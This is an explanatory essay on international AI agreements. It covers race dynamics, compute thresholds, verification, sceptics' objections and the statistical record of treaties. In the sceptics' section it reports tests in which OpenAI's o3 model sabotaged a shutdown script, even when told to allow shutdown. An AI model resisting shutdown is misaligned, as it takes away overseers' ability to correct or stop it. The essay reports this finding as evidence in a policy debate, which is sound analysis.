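# International agreements on AI: whether they can be strong enough, and whether they can be enforced

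## What problems are international agreements on AI meant to solve?

International agreements on AI are commitments between governments about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, will develop, test or use artificial intelligence. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which are built by a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China. People who want such agreements fear that criminals or states will use these models for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that humans will lose control of the systems. A government can pass laws at home to reduce these dangers, but its developers may then fall behind foreign rivals that don't slow down, and the restricted work may move to a country that permits it. International agreements are the usual proposal for dealing with both problems.

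### Why both sides race when both would rather not

Each difficulty is a coordination problem, in which parties acting in their own interests produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Suppose two states can each either hold back on frontier AI or race. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's ranking first.

| | B holds back | B races |
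|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so without either miscalculating, both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. A promise alone doesn't help much, because whoever breaks it first can still get 4. An agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by making it likely that the other side will discover a secret advance in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, starts from much the same ordering, in which a country that restrains itself alone is exposed, restraint by both benefits each of them, and each is still tempted to advance in secret.

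(Game theorists keep the phrase "coordination game" for an easier case, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by deviating. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use "mixed-motive" for games like the one in the table, where exploitation is a real danger.)

The table assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A government that thinks the dangers are small, or expects to win, may not. In that case, no agreement would benefit both sides, however well designed. In November 2026 President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same remarks he said that "we have to be careful", so it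 is not clear which outcome he prefers.

### The race and the haven

Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to go faster and take less care because the others might get ahead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and a country that slows its industry for safety's sake faces a similar trade-off if it thinks other countries will not do the same. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in capabilities and warned of a commercial race to the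 bottom. A country's legislature can impose a common speed on rival companies within its borders, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or its legal form, to a jurisdiction with laxer rules. A developer might build its next data centre in a country that requires no safety tests, or keep its engineers where they are and have a foreign subsidiary own and release the model. The country that receives the business may want only the investment and have no ambition to lead the world in AI.

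The race has few players and enormous stakes. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models developed in 2024 and China 24.2%, according to the count Bengio and colleagues use. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes the prize as a strategic advantage that no rival could match. Arbitrage, by contrast, has many possible players, each with a modest gain from being lax. Chatham House says most developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about getting access to it than about writing rules for it.

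Agreements are easier to make and keep when few states are involved. Lamberth and Scharre observe in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control was easier in the Cold War because only two superpowers had to agree. Two parties can watch each other closely, and each knows that its own cheating may end the deal. With a hundred parties, no single lax state does enough harm for the others to spend much on punishing it, yet one may be enough to host the activity the rest have forbidden. High stakes make agreements harder to keep. A state that gains little from laxity will give it up for a modest reward or under modest pressure, but a state that expects cheating to make it the dominant power of the century will be very hard to win over with rewards.

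An agreement may solve one of these problems without solving the other. A global standard for testing AI products could close off the havens, but it wouldn't slow the two leaders if both already met it. A treaty between only the United States and China could end their race but leave every other country free to take in the work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On those estimates, a two-country deal would gain time, but arbitrage would limit how much.

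The problems also make each other worse. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments that see AI as an arms race remove rules at home and avoid firm commitments abroad. A state that loosens its rules to keep up with a rival also unintentionally becomes a better refuge for developers from stricter places.

### Why most proposals count chips

A frontier model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model on vast amounts of text, images and other data, adjusting them each time it makes a mistake. The first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers house these chips in data centres, large buildings that use a lot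 of electricity. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A compute threshold is an amount of computing, in FLOP or in chips, above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors AI work. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose thresholds of both kinds. Their proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would have prohibited the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity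 of one H100, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit would make the ban on large training runs harder to evade. Running at half their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the case for counting chips, and most later proposals build on it. Data, algorithms and skilled people matter as well, but anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model at no cost and without removing the original. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can find large collections of them by their buildings and power use, officials can count them, and sellers can refuse to supply them. Only a few companies can carry out some of the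 steps in making chips, so governments can start counting there. The weak point is hidden capacity, the chips or data centres that an agreement's inspectors do not know about.

Chips are also only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what governments worry about. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the first training stage and from extra computing while the model is in use. A FLOP limit on training is less effective at restricting these improvements. Scher and colleagues accept this and would restrict some AI research as well as the hardware.

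### What it means for an agreement to work

Suppose every government signs a treaty never to train a model with more than 10^40 FLOP, which is over two thousand trillion times the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1. Nobody could use that much computing, so every government would comply without changing what it does.

Compliance means doing what an agreement says, and here it is total. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or outcomes that an agreement causes, compared with having no agreement, and here it is zero. The treaty also has no depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. This measure of depth comes from Downs and colleagues, who compare treaties to the pieces a school orchestra chooses to play. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.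 States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the treaties were easy to comply with.

An agreement can also change what states do even if they all violate it. Suppose a cap requires the leading states to halve their training runs, and they cut them by a third. None of them has complied, but the cap has still changed far more than the agreement with perfect compliance.

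Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are complying. Enforcement means imposing consequences for a violation, or using devices that physically prevent one. An agreement can have either without the other. Lamberth and Scharre note that the strategic arms treaty SALT I had no inspectors, and each superpower relied on its own intelligence services to check on the other. Those services could detect a missile, but deciding how to respond was a separate matter. For AI, verification might mean counting chips, auditing data centres and interviewing staff, while enforcement might mean sanctions, a cut-off of chip supplies, or hardware that will not start a large training run unless several parties consent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements about data centres within a few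 years if they made a serious effort. That conclusion does not cover whether anyone would act on what the inspectors found.

Detecting a violation does little good after breakout, the point at which the violator has gone too far for the other parties to respond in time. Inspection involves a transparency-security trade-off, because access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

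None of this depends on an agreement's legal form. A treaty binds its parties in international law, while a political declaration records what governments say they intend, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. One such declaration is the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026, in which the United States and nine partners promised to protect AI supply chains (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Some understandings are not written down. That same month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that binding agreements work best. States broke a binding ban when they used poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, which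 limits missile exports informally, has had some success. In their reading of the history, states mostly keep to limits because they fear that rivals will respond to a violation in kind.

### From hotlines to a ban

The mildest agreements only help governments talk to each other. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the US administration's name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which VOA described in mid-November as not yet operational. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* calls such steps confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no verification or enforcement. Amodei ranked stronger agreements by difficulty, as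 summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that build their own improved successors would be harder still. The last item, which DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* includes, is a substantial limit on the overall pace of AI development, or a pause. Detailed plans already exist for limits this strict. Under Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that Gan analyses, the United States and China would pause AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, with declared computing capacity, inspectors who count chips, and training only in audited data centres. Scher and colleagues propose a monitored ban on large training runs,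 set at a far lower level and kept for decades if need be.

Two questions are more useful than legal form for comparing these proposals: whether the agreement would change what the leading parties do, and whether it would survive an attempt to cheat. A hotline leaves little room for cheating, but it wouldn't change any training runs. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would change a great deal, which is why a party might try to break it in secret.

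## Why do sceptics expect AI treaties to change little?

Sceptics of AI treaties have different objections, some of which conflict. Several think that the United States and China want frontier AI too badly to give any of it up. Others expect a treaty to hold back American companies while Chinese ones carry on, and some doubt that anyone could measure or contain the technology. The political objections, about what governments want, could become false after a change of leader or a bad accident. Evidence can test the technical ones, about what inspectors can count or how quickly a rival can catch up.

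### States give up only what they can spare

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) put the chance that any treaty will limit frontier work in autocracies at "essentially zero". Dodge is a scholar of arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that governments compete over AI because it brings power, and that the United States and China want power for incompatible purposes. They think China would join an agreement only if its leaders expected to gain on the United States by doing so.

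Sceptics draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked and never can. Gray's "arms control paradox" is that the more strongly states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) illustrates this with the United States, which does not need a treaty to limit British or French weapons. It might want one with China or Russia, but those governments are arming to overturn the international order that Washington hopes to stabilise.

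As the Cold War was ending, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out the standard reply in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, arguing that enemies almost always have some military interests in common. If each side's missiles could destroy the other's on the ground, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, merely because it feared that the other was about to, and the result could be a war that neither wanted. Both would therefore gain from making the missiles harder to destroy. But Jervis conceded to Gray's side that arms control made its greatest progress while Gorbachev was liberalising the Soviet Union, and he gave that internal change more of the credit than any ingenuity in the negotiations.

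Still, the superpowers signed treaties when they were plainly enemies, which anyone who accepts the paradox has to explain. Trachtenberg explains it by arguing that the treaties failed. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, both sides gave up nationwide missile defences, and American officials expected this to make the Soviet Union feel less need for large offensive forces. The greatest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American missiles came afterwards. The officials were wrong, but we can't infer from the build-up what the Soviet Union would have built if America had had missile defences.

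Governments that want an advantage over each other can still reach an agreement, because it only needs terms that each side prefers to having no agreement. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments usually pursue disarmament, stability and advantage together, and that the Nixon administration did so when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. If China's leaders entered talks hoping to gain on the United States, they would be behaving like most negotiators.

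Scharre and Lamberth accept that arms control is rare and ask why it sometimes succeeds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they compare cases from ancient bans on poison to modern missile treaties. States want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can keep one when the limit is clear, when they can comply and check whether others do, and when few countries have to agree. The weapon's usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states have mostly given up gas and kept nuclear weapons, which can decide a war. Gas still has some military use, since even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Most states have refrained from using it anyway, partly for fear of getting gas in return.

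On these criteria frontier AI looks like a hard case. Only two countries matter much, which helps, but both expect the technology to be enormously valuable. How valuable it will be is less clear. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work) would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. Nobody could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that came second in AI would still be safe from invasion. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, so a government that wrongly expects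 to lose everything by coming second will race just as hard as if it were right.

Shared danger could also change what governments want. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty proposal, Scher argues that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that believed this would no longer think its best outcome was to race while others held back, so it would have much less reason to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg cite some evidence of a danger that doesn't depend on who wins the race. In tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Getting ahead of China would not make American models such as o3 easier to shut down, yet Dodge and Hochberg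 conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible.

The interests argument is therefore a forecast about what both governments will believe, and it is a good one if they continue to see each other as the main danger.

### Would only one side obey?

Dodge and Hochberg think China favours AI arms control partly because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone slowed down. They think it also expects to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't. The side that cheated would also keep learning about the restricted technology after the other had stopped. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, similarly say that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations".

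There is some evidence for the asymmetry. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of how states broke the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that democracies' domestic institutions made them somewhat more likely to keep observing a treaty that their opponent had violated. But violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". A secret training run might go unnoticed for much longer than a wartime violation such as a gas attack, which is hard to miss.

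A democracy can also be slow to react to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where Dodge and Trachtenberg work, argues that Washington comes to value the arms control process for its own sake, and so hesitates to confront violators and keeps observing agreements that the other side has broken. It does eventually leave, and Trachtenberg notes that the first Trump administration withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and from the Open Skies Treaty over Russian violations. Delay would do more harm in AI than it did with missiles, because the leaders in AI are only months apart.

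There are good reasons to refuse a treaty that relies on each government to police its own companies, but they don't apply to one that puts the same inspectors in both countries and releases each side if the other cheats. McBride and Thierer warn the United States against restricting itself unilaterally, but hardly any advocates of a pause ask it to do that. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined argument between a supporter and an opponent, points out that even the activist group Pause AI wants a treaty that China must also sign. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or might sign and secretly cheat.

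McBride and Thierer mention that China declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on the responsible military use of AI. This is weak evidence against Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing wants a treaty in order to break it, because a government that planned to ignore its promises would have had little to lose by signing. The United States could learn more by offering a treaty with strict inspection, which China would turn down if Dodge and Hochberg are right.

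### Who has a reason to sign?

Chatham House reaches a similar forecast without assuming that anyone means to cheat. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by itself if it wants to, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. International institutions have few powers of enforcement, and those that work by consensus drift towards whatever the least willing member will accept. Even a willing government would struggle to check what companies told it. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest data-centre companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone. (The comparison is less damning than it looks, because counting chips costs far less than buying them.)

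The claim about American incentives leaves out the main reason for a treaty: no American law can slow a Chinese company. If the administration feared what Chinese developers might build, it would have something to gain from a bargain, as would Beijing if it feared American developers. Chatham House's claim about current preferences is better supported, since Washington has mostly shielded its industry from regulation, though with exceptions. In June 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. The administration was willing to restrain a leading American company once it saw a security threat, despite opposing regulation, but it acted by its own order and asked nothing of China.

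China's objection is partly technical. It applies to inspections that require access to a model's weights, and whether a treaty could work without such inspections is an engineering question.

A crisis doesn't guarantee a strong agreement. Chatham House suggests that serious governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become more politically damaging than cooperating, and that may be right about the timing. Yet governments proposed a pandemic treaty in 2021, during a catastrophe that had reached all of them. Manheim, in *What Exactly Would an International AI Treaty Say* (2026), describes the result as a mixture of unrelated aims with no real commitments, under which each country keeps control of its own health system. Manheim attributes this to the governments never agreeing on what the treaty was for.

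Another common objection is that nobody can say what an AI treaty would contain. Manheim replies that negotiators seldom know the details when they begin. On Manheim's account, the nuclear powers shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war and worked towards it through separate agreements, including a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first strategic arms agreement in 1972. An AI treaty could likewise start from the aim that nobody builds superintelligence until it is known to be safe, and settle later which chips to track and where to set the thresholds. The objection is also out of date, because Scher and colleagues have published a draft treaty that includes specific numbers. Manheim doubts that governments will take up the draft, since they rarely accept a complete solution written before talks begin.

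Manheim's argument is a good answer to people who want every clause settled in advance, but it is less convincing on how much a shared goal will help negotiators reach agreement. His own example of an early failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal with the same goal and a different method, and the two sides reached no agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for about two decades. AI negotiators may not have that long, and Manheim admits that the world was lucky that nuclear arsenals grew slowly during those decades.

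### Counting something that isn't a weapon

An arms treaty typically names a weapon, limits its numbers and lets each side count. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI this way. The same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails or help design a protein, and an inspector would find the same chips in the same racks each time. They say states really compete over computing, chip factories, talent and electricity, and they deny that inspections or limits could work on the chip-hours, model weights, engineers and power that go into AI.

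Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear technology because its military and civilian forms look almost identical and it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology is confined to a few specialised facilities, so inspectors can visit a reactor without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors checking AI would have to see a great deal to be sure of anything, and much of what they saw would be secret. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these two traits the "dead zone" for arms control. They therefore think it is a mistake to model an AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. The collection's editors report broad agreement among its contributors that traditional arms control suits AGI badly.

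Much of the technical difficulty comes from trying to limit military AI while leaving civilian AI alone. A cap on the size of all training runs would avoid this, because it would apply whatever the model is for. Several Cold War treaties took a similar approach, as Scharre and Lamberth point out. They limited whole classes of missile, even though the two sides were worried about the nuclear warheads. Permitting conventional versions would have made the treaties harder to verify. But civilians had no use for those missiles, whereas a cap on training would hold back useful civilian models. That makes it politically harder to agree on than a limit on military AI alone.

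Scharre and Lamberth also look at how states tried to control industrial technology, an earlier general-purpose technology. No government in the late nineteenth century could have promised "no industrialisation", just as none could now promise "no AI". But between 1868 and 1936, governments made agreements about particular products of industry, including exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft. Many of these agreements failed, even though it was clear which weapons they covered. Submarines, for example, had to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which left them exposed to even a lightly armed one. This history supports narrow bans with clear lines, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, more strongly than it supports a general limit on frontier AI, because none of those treaties was meant to hold back chemistry or the internal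 combustion engine.

Dodge and Hochberg say that ceilings on the inputs to AI are impossible, but they also want the United States to deny China those inputs. These positions are partly compatible, because a seller can refuse to ship a chip without knowing how many the buyer already has, while enforcing a ceiling requires that knowledge. But if advanced chips are scarce and traceable enough for export controls to work, inspectors have a starting point for counting them.

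### If rivals can copy it within months

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or states can obtain powerful AI. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost, which a government can already afford, keeps falling as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. As training gets cheaper, watching data centres becomes less practical, so the controls would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. They would also leave the world relying on a single barrier. If someone leaked the weights of a restricted model, a society that had neglected its other defences would be poorly protected.

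In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that rival states can match the best models within months, so restrictions would delay them by months at most. Serious enforcement would mean licensing models, restricting those whose weights anyone can download, and perhaps controlling where researchers may travel. They compare such controls with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it abandoned after defeats in court.

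Sceptics disagree about how long chip controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, a question that matters as much to a treaty as to a blockade. Dodge and Hochberg believe that the chokepoints in chip production are real and could last up to ten years under strict controls. Kapoor and Narayanan think that export controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

The lag of a few months was also measured during a race, in which followers can study each new model, download some and train on the answers of others. Dodge and Hochberg think China's DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the answers of Western models. If the two leading countries stopped together, everyone else would have less to copy, and the gap might close more slowly. The argument from diffusion is therefore strongest against attempts to keep an existing capability from criminals and small states,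 and weaker against an agreement between the leaders not to build the next one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries have much reason to race. When a badly regulated AI product causes an accident, the harm falls mainly on the country that allowed it, so each government has its own reason to be careful. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. However, they exclude military AI from the comparison and treat cyberattacks separately. These are two of the main reasons for wanting a treaty. They call the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals speculative, meaning that it may turn out to be zero. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their premises, including the idea that advanced AI would spread slowly through the economy. If an advanced AI system could cause harm far beyond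 the country that built it, the comparison with power stations would fail.

### What the sceptics would do instead

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as it can and deny its adversaries chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people. They call this policy unilateral, but much of the supply chain is in allied countries, and they also ask for "allied industrial coordination" and pressure on allies. The policy has the same enforcement problem as a treaty, because the United States needs other governments to help enforce it. In February 2025, for example, it was Singapore that charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite the case as a sign of how badly the controls leak. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud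 services.

McBride and Thierer would also rely on American leadership, and they see no harm in dialogue as long as it produces no binding limits. Trachtenberg takes much the same view of nuclear weapons. Moving faster than rivals helps only if they can't quickly copy the results, so this policy also needs controls on access. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that racing already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps replies to such worries that a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do may be more dangerous than a fast and open race. But it would be difficult to keep the race open, since two governments racing for military advantage will want to hide their progress.

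Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union once deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the rockets stood above ground, because each government had made choices that happened to separate them. A cartel would still be an international agreement, though a smaller one, and its members could cheat by running military software on civilian machines.

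Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, which means helping society withstand harm from AI wherever it comes from. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get help finding flaws in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences. They admit that governments have done little of this so far, and they list international cooperation among the things that would help. Some of these measures can't work without it. A country can fix its hospitals' software on its own, but if it makes its DNA companies screen their orders, a terrorist can still buy from a company abroad that doesn't.

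## Do treaties in general change what states do?

The sceptics and their critics both argue from a few famous cases, mostly arms agreements, and can pick the ones that suit them. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties of all kinds, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them statistically. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic review of those measurements across the whole field.

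### What 224 studies found

The review searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 of them, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine. The review says that research of this kind needs to be better and broader.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The reviewers found no statistically significant effect in the intended direction in any of the other five fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. Some treaties were even associated with worse outcomes. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, give the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child as the worst case, because studies linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Studies linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade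 (GATT), which is not about child labour, to a fall in it.

These results show whether an effect can be distinguished from zero, not how large it is. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the plan for the review, proposed expressing each effect in standard deviations of the outcome, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.8 as large. For the finished review, the team instead converted the results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is, so it grows with the amount of data as well as the strength of the effect. A small effect in 150 countries over forty years can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in five countries. Trade treaties may therefore have small effects, and some of the other treaties may have useful effects that the data are too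 limited to detect.

Of the design features the reviewers examined in treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions, were associated with better results. The reviewers detected no effect from complaint procedures, oversight bodies or transparency requirements. Poirier told the science magazine Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms.

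That weakens the case for governing AI mainly by disclosure, though other research is more favourable to oversight. Creamer and Simmons describe evidence that human rights practices improve when states have to report to monitoring bodies. They document several ways this can happen: officials absorb the standards, governments learn how to meet them, campaigners at home use the reports to demand change, and the law itself develops. Most of these would be weaker for frontier AI. Campaigners can't mobilise against a secret training run, and learning how to comply would do little to restrain a government that wants to win a race.

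Treaties negotiated by smaller groups did better, especially groups of fewer than about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that large groups working by consensus weaken the text until everyone can accept it. They also report that treaties negotiated through economic bodies, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. But economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties, so this may be the same finding as the one about trade.

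Surprisingly, studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signing found the largest effects. Hoffman's *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, reports that ratification had much smaller effects and that entry into force, when a treaty becomes legally binding, had none. The reviewers infer that negotiating changes minds, because officials spend months with their counterparts while journalists and campaigners watch.

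There are other explanations. A government may sign after it has already decided to change, and the treaty then gets the credit for an earlier decision. Or it may change its policy to win over the other side's legislature. *Before ratification* finds that poorer countries in trade agreements with richer ones adopted car-emission standards after signing but before ratification. Its explanation is that they wanted to please influential groups in the partner country, whose consent they still needed. If that is right, the period between signing and ratification is a good time to ask for concessions. A government negotiating over AI could, for example, insist that the other side declare its data centres before the treaty takes effect.

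### What an average can hide

States choose which treaties to join, and this selection problem affects nearly all research on whether treaties work. A country that already plans to cut its emissions has good reason to sign a treaty requiring cuts. If researchers then compare members with non-members, the treaty will look effective even if it changed nothing.

Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen to them if they break them. If some of those governments were about to become more repressive anyway, the treaty will wrongly appear to have caused harm. Researchers can adjust for a country's wealth or past record, but they can't observe a government's intentions. *Drivers of compliance with international human rights treaties*, a review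 published by the British government, calls the statistical methods controversial and notes that case studies tend to be more favourable to treaties, though less systematic.

The finding about enforcement has the same weakness. The review can't establish whether penalties make states behave better or whether states accept penalties only in treaties they are already confident of keeping.

An average effect near zero can also hide treaties that work well. Suppose two out of ten treaties cut pollution by 40% and the other eight do nothing. The average cut is 8%, but the results vary so much that a standard statistical test on the ten couldn't distinguish that average from zero.

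*Big treaties, small effects* examines 27 trade agreements that the United States made with individual countries under a 1934 law. The agreements didn't raise total American imports from those countries, but they greatly increased imports of specific products from specific partners. It also argues that GATT and the WTO had no significant effect on total trade between their members. Economists have disputed the size of the WTO's effect for years, and their answers depend on the statistical method, so even the one positive finding in the review is less certain than it looks.

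Researchers can also mistake the success of a policy for the success of a treaty. Taxes and smoking bans can reduce smoking wherever governments adopt them. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* separates the question of whether such policies work from the question of whether the world needed a treaty to get governments to adopt them. Likewise, proof that testing AI models before release prevents accidents would not show that a treaty on testing had led anyone to test.

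### How far the record applies to AI

Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties with more than two parties. That excludes the strategic arms treaties, the ABM Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which were each made between two superpowers and are most like a deal between the United States and China. It also limits the finding that the trend favours small groups, because the data include no treaties between just two rivals.

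Hoffman and colleagues also restricted the outcomes they reviewed to effects on health and on the conditions that shape it. They counted armed conflict and trade among those conditions, but a study of whether a treaty had slowed a weapons programme might not have qualified. The null result for security is therefore weak evidence about whether two rivals can hold each other to a limit on a technology.

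The review also defines enforcement narrowly. Poirier described it to Nautilus as a provision for a specific sanction or consequence, delivered by a court, a committee or some other legal authority. The ABM Treaty had no such provision. Each superpower had to fear that the other would respond to a violation by building more weapons, which doesn't count as enforcement under the review's definition. An AI treaty that let each country resume training if the other cheated might not count either, although the prospect of a resumed race could be the main reason countries complied.

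For the same reason, the finding that transparency makes no difference may not carry over. Publishing a violation changes little if nobody intends to respond to it. Transparency matters much more between two rivals who are each ready to respond, because they need to know when to do so.

Most global conventions negotiated by consensus at the UN, with reporting duties and no penalties, have had no measurable effect. That is a strong reason to doubt an AI agreement of the same kind, and anyone proposing one should explain why it would be different.

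### Do states break treaties by accident?

Scholars were arguing about penalties long before anyone pooled the evidence. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued against relying on penalties. They held that states generally tend to keep their agreements, and that most lapses are problems to be managed. Their followers are known as the management school.

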